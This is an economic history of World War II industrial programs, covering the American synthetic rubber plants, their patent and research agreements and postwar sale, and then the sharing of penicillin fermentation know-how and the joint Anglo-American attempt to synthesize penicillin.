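The petroleum plants competed with the aviation fuel program. Butylene, a refinery gas, could go into either butadiene or 100-octane gasoline, and both programs needed the same components and skilled workers. Officials usually favored aviation fuel. In November 1943 the office of the Rubber Director, whom Roosevelt had appointed on the Baruch committee's advice, blamed the plants' delays on shortages of labor and critical parts. The following March it reported that more urgent war programs had held up some of the largest plants. The conflict eased in the summer of 1944, when the alcohol plants were making so much butadiene that refiners could divert butylene to gasoline for the air forces, which were flying more missions over Europe than forecast.

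The petroleum processes were also new, and engineers had trouble running them at full scale. Phillips's plant for making butadiene from butane reached at most 60 percent of its rated capacity in 1944 and 71 percent in 1945. A plant at Toledo used the process of Eugene Houdry, whom Rubber Reserve had turned away in 1942. It opened in June 1944 after repeated breakdowns and ran at 60 percent of capacity in 1945, so Houdry's supporters had been too optimistic as well. Standard's butylene process gave the least trouble, and Solo noticed that companies generally had fewer problems with methods they had spent longer developing. Standard had far more trouble with butyl. It finished the first unit at Baton Rouge early in 1943, had serious problems immediately, and did not settle on a satisfactory design until June 1944.

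Some attempts to save time caused delays. The February 1942 plan called for using spare refinery equipment, but construction under it didn't begin until nearly a year later, when refiners had little to spare. By then the plan had shrunk to separate deals with a few firms that owned old equipment. Several of the plants then had to replace much of their secondhand machinery with new.

Few of these problems concerned patents, and a licence could not have supplied more butylene or compressors. The main oil companies were exchanging butadiene processes directly, but Phillips could not get its plant above 71 percent of capacity. This suggests that companies still needed time to work on a new process even when they pooled their research. The agreements must have saved new operators some time in negotiation, but how much is unknown because no similar program ran without them.

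Know-how may have mattered more in the tire factories. Stocks of synthetic rubber rose from 43,806 tons to 104,495 in the first half of 1944 because manufacturers could not use it as fast as planners had assumed. They had to blend it with natural rubber for almost all products, and Field reports that aircraft and heavy truck tires could use no synthetic. Blends also took up to a third more labor to mill. From January to August 1944, a lack of milling capacity limited the industry's output, and manufacturers were also short of rayon cord for large tires. Smaller manufacturers might have adapted faster with access to the big four's secret compounding research, though neither Solo nor Field tries to measure the effect.

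### What the shortage cost

Field argues that the government could have avoided the problem by buying more natural rubber before the war. Another 1.34 million tons at 20 cents a pound would have cost about $600 million, and he estimates $180 million for warehousing. The synthetic program cost about $700 million to build, and running it for two years at $2 million a day brings the total to $2.16 billion. By this calculation, a stockpile would have saved $1.38 billion, roughly two thirds of what the government spent on the atomic bomb.

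The estimate is rough. The United States imported just over a million tons of rubber in 1941, its biggest year of stockpiling, so the government would have had to find more than another year's worth of imports at that rate. Field assumes that growers in Southeast Asia could have supplied it at the going price, because a producers' cartel was holding back much of their capacity. His comparison also leaves out the value of the synthetic plants after the war.

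Field describes several other costs without estimating them in dollars. Tire factories used more labor, and the rubber program took materials that other war industries needed. To save tires, the government rationed gasoline and imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which made it harder for people to get to work. The greatest potential harm was military. The United States used about 222,000 more tons of rubber in 1944 than in 1943, and Field takes this as a rough measure of what an invasion of France required. If the Allies had invaded in 1943, they would have been more than 80,000 tons short even after using the entire American stockpile of natural rubber. They were also short of landing craft, so rubber alone did not determine the date of the invasion.

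Field blames Jesse Jones for delaying the program and Standard for steering it towards petroleum. Solo thought that, for the war, nearly all the investment in petroleum plants was wasted. In August 1944 the alcohol plants were producing at a rate of 412,544 tons a year. Another 163,000 tons of capacity would have been enough to match the peak output of 1945, but the government had built 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity. Solo's judgment relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1942 could have counted on the alcohol plants running at almost twice their rating. Petroleum was also the cheaper raw material in the long run.

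### Why an operator might ignore a better process

The patent agreements had a more direct effect on how companies ran the plants. Suppose, as an illustration, that a plant makes 100 million pounds of butadiene a year. At the royalty ceiling of 1/8 cent a pound, the operator receives $125,000 a year, and keeps all of it if the plant uses only the operator's own inventions. If the operator adopts a rival's patented process that cuts the cost by one cent a pound, the plant saves $1 million a year. The government gets the entire saving because it pays the plant's costs, and the rival can claim up to $125,000 of the royalty. The operator could therefore lose up to $125,000 a year by adopting the better process.

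A company that owned its plant would make the opposite choice because it would keep the $1 million. It could pay the rival several times the wartime royalty and still come out ahead.

Dow later presented the operators with much the same decision. With Polymer, a Canadian company, it developed a catalyst that it said would yield 20 percent more butadiene from the same petroleum, but using it required expensive new machinery. Under the cost-plus-fee system, no operator had a financial reason to find out whether Dow was right, and the claim was still unproven when Solo wrote.

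Operators also had little reason to improve their own methods. They received a fixed fee and a fixed royalty on each pound, so they could earn more by producing more, as the government wanted in 1943, but not by producing more cheaply. They also had almost no way to benefit from what they contributed. Solo concluded that they had none once they had signed, but his own account of the butadiene rules shows an exception, because an inventor could claim royalties from a rival that adopted its process. However, the rival decided whether to adopt the process, and it stood to lose exactly what the inventor would gain.

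These were small sums for large oil companies. At 1/8 cent a pound, all the butadiene made in 1944 would have earned about $1.4 million in royalties, less than the cost of running the rubber program for a day. Companies probably didn't turn down good processes just to protect that money. The eventual sale of the plants gave them a stronger motive, because a plant built around its operator's patents would be worth more to that operator than to any other bidder.

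GR-S had no royalties to protect, and under its free licences a company that improved the rubber gave the improvement to its competitors.

### Forty million dollars of research

The government therefore paid for research directly, spending $40.9 million by the middle of 1952. Industrial companies received $24.4 million, universities $12.9 million, and other institutions and individuals the rest. More than half of the universities' share went to the University of Akron for running the government's rubber-testing laboratory. Committees drawn from the companies and universities distributed the money, so the people who chose the projects often worked for the organizations that received the contracts. Rubber Reserve owned the results and could pass them to every operator.

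Officials wanted this research to produce a synthetic that built up less heat when flexed, so that it could replace natural rubber in heavy tires. They also wanted GR-S to become good and cheap enough to compete with natural rubber in peacetime. In 1953 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), Rubber Reserve's parent, defended the spending by citing two achievements, cold rubber and oil-extended rubber. Solo found that companies outside the subsidized program had brought both into use.

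Until 1950 only four substantial companies in the industry, Phillips, General Tire, Dow and Polymer, worked without government research contracts. The Canadian government owned Polymer but left it to support itself from its own profits, with its own staff and a free choice of products. Because Polymer was in this group, Solo was not simply comparing private firms with public ones.

Cold rubber is GR-S polymerized at a lower temperature, which makes it stronger. By various estimates, tires with cold rubber treads lasted 10 to 30 percent longer than tires with natural rubber treads. Goodrich knew of cold rubber's advantages before the war. The company's research chiefs told Solo that they had put nine patents covering a complete process into the government pool and had suggested making cold rubber from the start. Officials had refused because refrigeration machinery was scarce. The wartime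 head of the government's rubber research gave another reason: manufacturers did not want to change their methods again in the middle of a crisis.

Neither obstacle outlasted the war, but Goodrich still did not develop the process. Its researchers explained that they had a government contract covering GR-S. The company could not profit from an invention in that field or hold one back for later, so they did the projects the committees assigned and sent in their reports.

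Meanwhile American investigators had returned from Germany with enthusiastic accounts of the same process, which German chemists had developed in the laboratory. Officials circulated the accounts and filed them, but Phillips acted on them, taking the process through the pilot stage and arranging for tire tests. Phillips made butadiene for the government but not GR-S, and it hoped to enter the rubber business by buying plants when they came up for sale. The RFC, which Solo heard was desperate for a promising line of research, began developing cold rubber only in 1949.

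Oil-extended rubber also started at Goodrich, with a young chemist named Pfau. Untreated GR-S is tough but too stiff to make into tires, so manufacturers added a chemical that cut its long molecules into shorter ones. This softened the rubber but weakened it. Pfau thought he could leave the molecules long and soften the rubber with oil, which was cheaper than the butadiene and styrene it would replace. His experiments went well, but Goodrich's managers weren't interested. Developing the idea would have cost money, and there were plausible objections, such as the risk that oil would seep through the tire and rot its fabric.

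Pfau took the idea to General Tire, which hired him to continue the work. General operated a government rubber plant but would have had to disclose anything it developed there, so it went to Polymer in Canada instead. The two companies brought out oil-extended rubber in 1951, with raw materials costing perhaps 20 percent less than for ordinary GR-S. During the Korean War, General tried to sell the process to the RFC without explaining it, but by then the RFC's researchers could guess what it was. The RFC paid another tire company to develop a competing version, and its researchers set out to prove that General had nothing it could patent.

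Goodrich pursued one major invention of its own. In 1955, six months after the government sold the plants, Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone each announced that it had made a synthetic with much the same composition as natural rubber. The government had wanted a full replacement for natural rubber throughout the program, but its committees had not assigned this line of research. Goodrich patented its process, and the Justice Department sued, relying on a clause in Goodrich's contract that gave the government all results within a defined field, regardless of who paid for the work.

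### How far the evidence supports Solo

Solo wrote that the subsidized program "never transcended mere routine", and he blamed its incentives rather than its scientists. The Goodrich cases support him. The company had the knowledge behind cold rubber and employed the man who thought of extending rubber with oil, but it did nothing with either idea. Solo also found no further important developments from Phillips or General after they joined the program.

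The RFC's researchers replied that chemists had long used oil to soften rubber and had already published experiments with oil-extended synthetics, so General had not discovered anything new. Solo answered that this made the researchers' failure to develop the process more remarkable. He seems right on that point, but the earlier work does show that General contributed more to developing the process than to discovering it.

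The case is weaker for the war years. Officials passed over cold rubber then because machinery was scarce and the change would have been disruptive, and they might have done so under any patent rules. Congress ended the GR-S exchange in 1946, so most of what Solo describes took place under the postwar research contracts. Those contracts also gave a company's results to its competitors, but the emergency was over. Patriotism or the fear of losing the war may have made companies more willing to work on those terms in 1943.

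The rules after the war were also less uniform than his argument suggests. According to Steelman's 1950 White House report, from March 1946 to March 1949 the companies in the GR-S exchange could charge newcomers a reasonable royalty for inventions they had funded themselves. Phillips was working on cold rubber in roughly those years. Goodrich may also have had some chance of earning royalties on it, depending on the terms of its research contract. Its lack of interest might have been due as much to its plans for other products as to the contract.

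Four outsiders are a small sample, and they differed from the other companies in more than their contracts. Phillips wanted to enter the rubber business, and General was smaller than the four leading tire makers. Such companies might have tried harder under any system. The outsiders also drew on other people's research. Phillips started from German work that the government had collected and distributed, and Pfau had done his first experiments at Goodrich's expense. Cold rubber seems to have needed both sharing and the hope of private gain, since Phillips got the theory from the government's reports and paid for the development because it hoped to build its own business.

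Standard's work on butyl allows a comparison within one company. Solo found that the technology stagnated while Standard ran the government's butyl plants for a fixed fee. When butyl inner tubes cracked in cold weather, hurting Polymer's sales in Canada, Polymer asked Standard for help. Standard had no ready answer, so Polymer solved the problem itself by adding oil, although Standard later said it had found a solution too. Once Standard owned the plants, it introduced many minor improvements. But new tubeless tires were destroying butyl's main market, inner tubes, at the same time, which would have pushed any owner to look for new uses.

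The 1955 announcements are harder to interpret. Three companies may have succeeded at nearly the same time because the chemistry had only just become possible. But six months is very little time to invent and test a new rubber, so they had probably started while the contracts were still in force. They had evidently kept the work quiet, because the announcements surprised the government. Solo also judged the program by what reached the factories, which leaves out whatever the university research did to train chemists or contribute to later inventions.

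Besides patents, he suggested prizes for solving important problems, and contracts that paid well for success and little or nothing for failure. Above all, he wanted someone in the government who understood the technology and whose career depended on the results.

### The end of the agreements and the sale of the plants

The companies wanted to end the exchanges long before the government was ready to give up the plants. The GR-S exchange closed in 1946, the styrene agreement ended in 1948, and the butadiene and butyl agreements ended in 1952. Rubber Reserve resisted each time, because it depended on the companies for research and was losing its claim to their results. Solo presumed that the companies wanted to build up patents and know-how before the plants were sold. Once the agreements ended, they could keep some of their privately funded work secret, and Rubber Reserve's new research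 contracts covered only part of the field. An outsider considering a bid had to assume that the companies running the plants knew things they had not disclosed.

An official committee had drawn up a plan to sell the main plants in 1946, but there were too few buyers. Du Pont took the neoprene plant, and chemical companies bought four of the five styrene plants because styrene had many other uses. Steelman's report proposed limiting how much capacity one company could buy and telling bidders in advance what a "reasonable" royalty meant. The Korean War interrupted these plans, and the Eisenhower administration did not revive them. Under an act of August 1953, a three-man commission invited bids, and in January 1955 it recommended selling 689,600 tons of GR-S capacity and 90,000 tons of butyl capacity.

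Most plants went to the companies that had been running them. Only Standard and its affiliates bid for the butyl plants. Each GR-S plant drew a single bid, from its operator, except the one in Los Angeles, which a Shell subsidiary won. The eight butadiene plants drew more competition, with 15 bidders, but seven of the plants went to bidders connected with their previous operation.

Solo put much of the blame on patents. For more than ten years operators had been installing their own patented methods in public plants, and they now warned buyers that they would charge for the use of those methods. Standard listed 163 patents on butyl rubber alone. Phillips intended to charge for trade secrets as well as patents, and it claimed royalties on two butadiene plants that other companies operated. The commission sent bidders a thick collection of the old agreements and declined to interpret them.

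The bids do not fit this explanation well. According to Steelman, a buyer of a GR-S plant could apparently get all the rights needed for its operations as of 1950 without paying royalties. Yet only one GR-S plant attracted an outside bidder. The butadiene plants carried heavier patent claims, but several chemical companies bid for them. Those companies could use butadiene in other products, whereas most GR-S went to the tire makers that already ran the GR-S plants. A newcomer would have had to sell its rubber to its own competitors. That problem and the operators' long experience probably discouraged more bidders than the patents did. No GR-S operator bid for another's plant either. Solo wondered whether the companies had an understanding, but he offered no direct evidence of one.

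The operators gained most from the sale. They had learned a new industry while the government paid the costs, and many were the only bidders for their plants. The commission reported that the prices covered about 99 percent of what it would cost to replace the plants, after allowing for depreciation and obsolescence. The government may therefore have received a fair price, though it had few competing offers to check the figure against. Standard and its licensees kept control of butyl. Rubber Reserve had prevented General and Phillips from making the profits they had hoped for from their early work on oil-extended and cold rubber, but Phillips did get the butadiene plant at Borger, Texas.

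## Penicillin from mold: sharing strains and production methods

The companies in the American penicillin program had very few patents to pool. Penicillin is an antibiotic, a drug that acts against bacteria, and certain molds make it naturally. The Oxford University team that first isolated it chose not to patent it (Garrison 2021, *Ensuring that intellectual property rights aren't a barrier to scaling-up*). By the time it reached the United States, nobody could patent it there (Bud 2011, *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics*). Instead, the companies had know-how and living molds, which they could share or keep from one another.

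Alexander Fleming noticed the mold's effect on bacteria in London in 1928, but his extracts were impure and soon lost their strength, so he gave up on making a drug from them. About ten years later Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem at Oxford, where their colleague Norman Heatley found a way to extract the active substance in a stable form. He grew the mold in any shallow vessel he could find, including pie dishes and hospital bedpans, according to the University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution*. In February 1941 the team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* recounts that he improved remarkably within days, but the penicillin ran out and he died.

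### Why it was hard to make

Chemists measured penicillin in units of antibacterial strength, and one patient needed about a million. In 1941 a milliliter of the liquid in which the mold grew contained about 4 units (Sampat 2015, *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals*), so treating one patient took all the penicillin in 250 liters. By 1944 the yield had reached 900 units per milliliter, and a little over one liter held enough. In practice producers needed more liquid, because they lost some of the drug while extracting it.

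The mold also needs air. Producers first grew it as a mat on the surface of still liquid in thousands of flasks and milk bottles. A deep tank takes much less space and labor, but air has to reach the mold throughout the liquid. Operators had to pump in air and stir the tank without breaking up the mold cells or letting in other microbes. Contamination in a tank can ruin the whole batch, a much larger loss than a single bottle.

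Then chemists had to recover a small amount of an unstable substance from a large volume of liquid. BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* (1943) reported that companies still sometimes lost batches during refining. According to the Good Science Project, someone in Pfizer's boardroom called the mold "as temperamental as an opera singer" and complained that yields were low and purification was difficult.

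A published description of the method was of limited help with any of these problems.

### From Oxford to Peoria

Florey first looked for help in Britain. Kemball Bishop, a small London firm, made citric acid in shallow trays under licence from Pfizer, then a chemical company in Brooklyn. Kemball Bishop adapted its trays to penicillin but had no experience with deep tanks. Larger British companies were busy with other war work. In July 1941 Florey and Heatley flew to the United States with their mold, ready to explain everything they had learned and hoping to get enough penicillin for clinical trials in return.

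An old friend of Florey's at Yale introduced them to Charles Thom, a microbiologist at the Department of Agriculture, who sent them to the department's new laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Several of its chemists had recently moved there from Arlington, Virginia. In the 1930s they had used molds to make gluconic acid, an industrial cleaner, by pumping air into the liquid under pressure, so they had experience both with Penicillium molds and with growing molds submerged in liquid.

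One of them, Andrew Moyer, quickly showed how to get much more penicillin by feeding the mold corn steep liquor, a nutrient-rich by-product of corn processing. *What's in a Name?* describes this, together with the discovery of a higher-yielding species, as a key breakthrough. The staff looked for better molds in samples from kitchens and cheese factories, and in soil that Army pilots had collected around the world. The best one came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria market, according to MIT Technology Review, and manufacturers still use its descendants.

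The Peoria laboratory made its strains and methods available to American companies. By law, its discoveries were in the public domain within the United States, but Moyer sought patents abroad. This later caused resentment in Britain, because Florey and Heatley had brought him the mold.

Strains were unusually easy to share. A company that received a few spores of a better mold could grow as much as it wanted without understanding why the mold was better. The company still had to learn how to run its tanks, but the mold itself provided part of the improvement. Strains were also easy to withhold. *What's in a Name?* reports that German officials asked the Pasteur Institute in France for Fleming's mold and received one that did not make penicillin.

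### Persuading the companies

On the same trip Florey met A. N. Richards, who led OSRD's medical committee and promised to do everything possible to speed up production. Late in 1941 the committee arranged meetings between Vannevar Bush, the Peoria laboratory and four companies: Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. Gross and Sampat report that most of the companies were reluctant to take part.

Merck and Pfizer worried that penicillin production would contaminate their other work, and they wanted more proof from Peoria before investing. OSRD was also organizing an effort to synthesize penicillin chemically, which could have made a new fermentation plant worthless. Even a company with no secrets to lose could have had these doubts, which were mainly about whether the investment would pay.

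OSRD left the companies to pay for their own production work. It sent them progress reports from Peoria, passed information between them and helped them obtain antitrust clearance to cooperate. It also helped them get equipment through the WPB and found academic scientists to evaluate their samples. Because the companies were spending their own money, OSRD had less power to demand their results than a research contract would have given it. Each company seems to have had considerable freedom to decide what to tell the others.

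Three of them cooperated more closely. Merck and Squibb agreed in February 1942 to share their penicillin research, and Pfizer joined in September. Like the five companies that exchanged information on Buna S, each had something useful to offer the others. But the agreement by itself did not help companies outside the group, and a small producer had little to offer in exchange for joining.

Clinical results were easier to share because every producer benefited from evidence that penicillin worked, and none had to reveal how it made the drug. The companies agreed that OSRD's medical committee should organize all the testing while penicillin was scarce. They gave the committee their output free at first and later sold it at cost. A group of medical experts supplied hospitals with free penicillin in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. The results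 persuaded the armed forces to adopt penicillin widely, which gave companies a reason to build larger plants.

### Elder's program

The War Production Board took charge of expanding production in 1943. It approached 175 companies and chose about 20, based on their experience with penicillin, fermentation and other biological products, and on their staff and facilities. Historians usually give the number as 20, but a wartime Schenley Laboratories advertisement in the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic* counts Schenley and "the 20 other firms designated by the government", for a total of 21.

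Albert Elder, who ran the program, said that maximum production depended on "the efficient harnessing of the 'know-how' recently developed". He thought one producer might improve the process so much that using the new method in every plant could quickly meet the country's entire need. With 20 plants of equal size making all the penicillin, a method that doubled a plant's yield would raise national output by 5 percent if one owner kept it secret, but would double output if all 20 plants used it.

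The WPB gave the companies know-how from government research and asked them to share their own with each other. It also paid universities to study problems holding up production. Some of the resulting papers reached the Wellcome Foundation, a British drug company, whose archive holds the *Penicillin Conference Reports* (1943–1945). The reports include WPB research from Pennsylvania State College and papers from a conference of penicillin producers.

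British companies also sent people to look at American plants. Boon and Hawes (1943) recorded in *Report on Penicillin Research and Production in the United States of America* what they had learned that spring from visits to Merck, Pfizer, Lederle, Eli Lilly and other manufacturers. W. R. Boon worked for Imperial Chemical Industries. In February 1944 a minister told Parliament that Boon was in the United States again, with Harry Jephcott of Glaxo, on behalf of the government's penicillin committee (Hansard, 1944).

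The US government gave producers several incentives to take part. By September 1943 the WPB had secured a top priority rating for new penicillin plants, which let them get scarce materials ahead of most other projects. Companies could also deduct the cost of their plants from taxable income faster than usual. The government was the main buyer during the war and paid cost-plus prices. At first it dealt with a few companies, but eventually it was willing to buy from any company that could show it knew how to make the drug.

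Private companies put up nearly three quarters of the $30 million spent on penicillin plants, whereas most of the rubber companies ran government plants for a fee. Cost-plus prices gave a penicillin producer little immediate reward for cutting its costs. But it usually owned its plant, so it could expect to profit after the war from anything it learned there, including from its rivals.

### How open the exchange was

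Quinn's *Rethinking Antibiotic Research and Development* (2013) attributes the program's success to government stewardship, cooperation within the industry and the open exchange of scientific information. Quinn also says the program did not rely on economic enticements, which is hard to accept because the companies received tax relief, priority for materials and a guaranteed customer. Sampat, following the economic historian Peter Temin, says wartime subsidies, technical help and the guaranteed market made the work profitable.

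The claim about open exchange is better supported, though the companies were less willing than it implies. Much of what later writers say about this comes from Peter Neushul's 1993 history of the program. Garrison, who relies on Neushul, says that the larger companies, such as Merck, Pfizer and Squibb, were reluctant to share everything, but that the techniques and productive strains reached all the producers. Garrison says that the WPB asked companies to share, but Sampat, citing the same history, says that the government forced them to exchange technical information, including some patented processes.

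Both descriptions may be fair. The WPB controlled access to building materials, so a company that wanted a new plant would have found it hard to refuse the board's requests. Officials could check fairly easily whether a company had shared a strain, but not whether it had withheld know-how about running its tanks.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Economic report on antibiotics manufacture* (1958) is another important source for the early period. Its staff had copies of WPB letters and summaries of meetings with penicillin producers, according to a National Archives list of the commission's files. Gross and Sampat cite the report, along with Neushul, for Merck's and Pfizer's reluctance to invest in 1941. The companies became reluctant to share their methods once they had working processes to protect.

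Quinn and Garrison were also arguing about current policy. Quinn wanted governments to rely less on commercial incentives for new antibiotics, and Garrison, writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, wanted companies to share their knowledge of vaccine production. Neither argument depends on the wartime companies having been generous, but a reader of either could easily get too simple a picture of how the WPB got those companies to cooperate.

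Payments after the war suggest that the American companies still had valuable know-how to sell. In the decade to 1956, Glaxo paid Merck half a million pounds, about 3 percent of Glaxo's net profits. Bud explains that Glaxo was paying for unpatented know-how in deep fermentation. Many people in Britain thought the payments were royalties on a British discovery, but Merck investigated and confirmed that it was receiving no royalties from Britain. Jephcott's visit in 1944 had evidently not taught Glaxo everything it needed, although Merck may have developed some of this know-how after the war.

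Merck made India a similar commercial offer, proposing to help build a penicillin plant in return for fifteen years of royalties and further payments after that. The World Health Organization and UNICEF offered equipment, money and know-how for a public plant, on condition that India share its improvements with other public plants in a planned international network. This condition was much like a grant-back. India accepted the public offer, and the plant opened in 1955.

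### What raised output

The table shows monthly American penicillin output as Gross and Sampat report it, drawing mostly on James Phinney Baxter's 1946 history of OSRD. The last column assumes a million units per patient.

| Date | Units a month | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| December 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
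| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

The figure for December 1943 is probably much too low. It would have been enough for about 100 patients a week, but in September 1943 BusinessWeek reported that the Army's surgeon general thought capacity was already enough for a few hundred. The December figure would also mean that output rose more than 270-fold in the next six months. The surgeon general's estimate also makes it hard to believe Gross and Sampat's statement that by 1943 there was enough penicillin for Allied troops and civilians. The figure for June 1944 is more reliable, since Garrison also gives about 100 billion units a month by the Normandy landings.

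Over the same period, the cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than a dollar. At a million units per patient, the cost of treatment fell from $200 to under $10.

Between 1941 and June 1944, monthly penicillin output rose about 11,750-fold, while the yield per milliliter rose 225-fold, from 4 units to 900. If every plant had achieved that yield, the remaining increase, roughly 52-fold, would have come from growing mold in more liquid and losing less of the drug in recovery. The average plant probably got fewer than 900 units, in which case extra tanks and better recovery account for more of the growth. Even so, better yields must have been a large part of it.

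Much of the improvement in yield came from the strains and corn-steep medium of the public laboratory in Peoria. The laboratory deserves credit for this research and for successfully sharing it with American companies for free. Unlike a company sharing with its rivals, it sold no penicillin, so it lost nothing when a company used its mold.

The larger tanks owed more to money and to Pfizer's earlier work on fermentation. James Currie, a government chemist, had discovered in 1917 that a common mold could make citric acid from sugar, and Pfizer hired him to develop the process. He tried deep tanks but couldn't make them work, so he used shallow trays. In 1929 the company tried deep fermentation again, this time to make gluconic acid in flasks of about a liter. The method still looked unpromising. A German paper of the time reported that it converted 19 percent of the sugar in 40 days, compared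 with 90 percent in a shallow layer.

Jasper Kane, who had started at Pfizer as Currie's assistant, led the company's work on penicillin. His team built a 7,000-gallon (about 26,500-liter) fermenter in the autumn of 1943 and a larger installation early in 1944. Pfizer's experience with tanks was far more valuable when combined with a better mold. A full 7,000-gallon tank would have held enough penicillin for about 106 patients at the yields of 1941, compared with nearly 24,000 at 900 units per milliliter.

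Bud argues that histories of penicillin have neglected the earlier work on fermentation. Before the war, chemists at Pfizer and the Department of Agriculture belonged to a loose network that extended to Prague and Delft. They read one another's papers and used one another's patents, and a Wisconsin microbiologist went to Prague to study with Konrad Bernhauer, a leading specialist in fermentation. Much of the wartime program's know-how therefore came from twenty years of ordinary research and business. Pfizer had funded its part of that research because it hoped to make money from citric and gluconic acid.

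That history explains how Pfizer was able to build its tanks, but companies without the same experience still had to learn. Richards later said that the WPB's efforts to spread information had greatly increased productivity. He was not neutral, since he had helped start the program. But his claim is plausible for the newer producers, because a company that had never grown a mold in a tank had much more to gain from the exchange than Pfizer did.

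Researchers in the Netherlands made penicillin by their own methods during the German occupation and put it on sale in 1946, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017). Delft was a center of prewar fermentation research, and Bud reports that the work there went on without German approval. A skilled group could evidently make penicillin without the American exchange, but the Dutch drug reached the market about two years after American companies were mass-producing theirs. We can't infer much about the value of sharing from this delay, because the Dutch were also hiding their work from an occupying army.

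Bernhauer, an active Nazi and a member of the SS, had the German government's approval and developed his own deep fermentation process for penicillin in Prague. But Germany gave the drug little priority until the end of the war, and his expertise was of little use without the materials and money that American producers received.

Japanese scientists also made small amounts of penicillin during the war, without American help. After the war, Merck lent Jackson Foster, one of its fermentation experts, to the American occupation authorities to teach Japanese manufacturers. He used internal Merck documents but often left out the details and encouraged the manufacturers to apply their own long experience in microbiology. Japan later became a major producer. This fits the view that sharing works best with people who already know the field, though peace and American support must also have helped.

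### The turn to patented antibiotics

By the end of the war many American companies knew how to make penicillin, which was unpatented, and competition drove its price down. Penicillin and streptomycin, another early antibiotic, eventually became so cheap that producers sold large amounts for animal feed, according to Time's *Government Dissent on Wonder Drugs*. John McKeen, Pfizer's president, said making the two drugs was a way to "lose your shirt in a hurry".

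This was close to what companies had feared about sharing. Competitors could eventually have entered the market anyway because penicillin was not patented, but the wartime program gave them working plants and much of the necessary know-how at the same time.

Streptomycin came from the laboratory of Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers in New Jersey. Under a 1939 agreement, Merck supported his work in return for exclusive rights to any patents. When one of his students found in 1943 that streptomycin acted against tuberculosis, Waksman persuaded Merck to accept a non-exclusive licence so that the price would stay low. The Patent Office granted a patent on streptomycin itself, even though it came from a natural organism, which made it easier for companies to patent later antibiotics and hold monopolies on them.

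Lederle and Pfizer soon found new antibiotics, chlortetracycline and oxytetracycline, by searching soil samples. These worked against a wider range of bacteria than penicillin. Each company patented its drug and kept all production for itself. Sampat cites Federal Trade Commission figures showing that many companies made the early penicillins and streptomycin, but later antibiotics typically had only one producer or a few. Drug companies also hired large sales forces to promote their brands to doctors.

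Companies with overlapping patent claims on a closely related drug, tetracycline, reached agreements that critics described as price fixing. The commission brought charges over antibiotic patents, including Pfizer's. McKeen denied that Pfizer had conspired, fixed prices or misused its patents.

Sharing does not seem to have weakened companies' incentive to improve penicillin during the war. They raised their yields quickly, and they expected to keep their plants. After the war, most showed little interest in the difficult work of synthesizing penicillin and preferred to look for new drugs they could patent. Low profits were probably one reason. Another was that penicillin did almost nothing against tuberculosis and many other infections, so companies would have had good reason to look for new antibiotics even if penicillin had stayed expensive.

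The companies also ended the war much better equipped for that search. They had learned to grow microbes on a large scale and had built up research staffs, partly with public help. Despite McKeen's complaint, the wartime producers did well out of penicillin. Companies that had joined the program or entered soon after the war still produced a large share of the drug in the 1970s.

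## The joint attempt to synthesize penicillin

While companies were learning to grow penicillin in tanks, chemists in the United States and Britain were trying to make it without mold. According to *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022), OSRD's medical committee thought this was the surer route to mass production and spent more on it than on fermentation. But nobody knew how to make the molecule, or even how its atoms were arranged. The companies working on synthesis were therefore pooling research towards a discovery they might never make, unlike the rubber companies, which had pooled processes that mostly existed already.

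### Why every company feared a rival's success

*Antibacterial Warfare* (Short 2021) gives three reasons for attempting a synthesis. Penicillin from mold was impure and very expensive, and chemists on both sides of the Atlantic expected to find a way to synthesize it fairly soon. A gram of crude penicillin cost at least $100 and was only about 5 percent pure, so a gram of the drug itself cost $2,000 or more. Even in April 1944, pure penicillin cost about $45,000 a pound, or roughly $100 a gram.

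Not everyone shared the optimism. *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) cites in its notes minutes from October 1942 in which Merck's chemical research committee still had reservations about committing itself to synthesis. In April 1944, a trade paper reported that Roger Adams, an Illinois chemist who advised the government, had warned that success was not "just around corner".

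A cheap synthesis could have made the fermentation plants obsolete, and Swann notes that thirteen companies built theirs entirely at their own expense. Suppose nine companies were equally likely to find the synthesis. Working alone, each would have had a one-in-nine chance of controlling the drug and an eight-in-nine chance of owning a plant it might have to close. If they pooled their research and licensed the results, each could expect to use the process no matter who found it. A company might therefore want to join the pool for protection, even if it disliked helping its competitors.

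Officials worried about the same patents. The British already had to pay an American patent owner to enrich food with vitamin D, although British scientists had done much of the earlier research. Garrison, drawing on a 2008 article by Robert Bud, reports that the British ambassador in Washington feared that a single patent owner could block a step in making penicillin or charge an "extortionate tribute" for it. One proposal was to assign every penicillin patent to a national trust, but the two governments chose to leave patents with the companies and control the licences.

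### The contractors and their reports

In October 1943 Richards was discussing terms with the drug companies' presidents. On 17 November Vannevar Bush asked the biochemist Hans Clarke to lead an advisory group, with Adams and Robert Coghill of the Peoria laboratory, to recommend contractors. They reported two days later. Swann suggests that they may have relied on what they already knew about the companies, or may have been at work since October.

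The companies were Abbott, Lilly, Merck, Parke-Davis, Pfizer, Squibb, Upjohn, and Winthrop working jointly with Heyden. Cornell and the University of Michigan also signed contracts, and Sampat also lists a Department of Agriculture laboratory. On 7 December Donald Nelson, the WPB chairman, signed a proposal for the companies to collaborate. The Federal Trade Commission later judged that his signature had removed the antitrust risk, but historians whom Swann cites thought the companies were not fully protected until June 1944, six months after the work began.

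In Britain the Medical Research Council, a government agency, ran the program through a committee on penicillin synthesis. Ernst Chain and Edward Abraham had begun the chemical work at Oxford early in the war, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and the Wellcome laboratories were also studying the molecule. British companies, too, had found it difficult to cooperate. The Wellcome Collection's *Memorandum of an Agreement between TRC and ICI in regard to penicillin* describes a file that includes a letter of December 1941 about "abortive negotiations" between ICI and Wellcome. TRC was the Therapeutic Research Corporation, a joint research company that several British drug firms set up.

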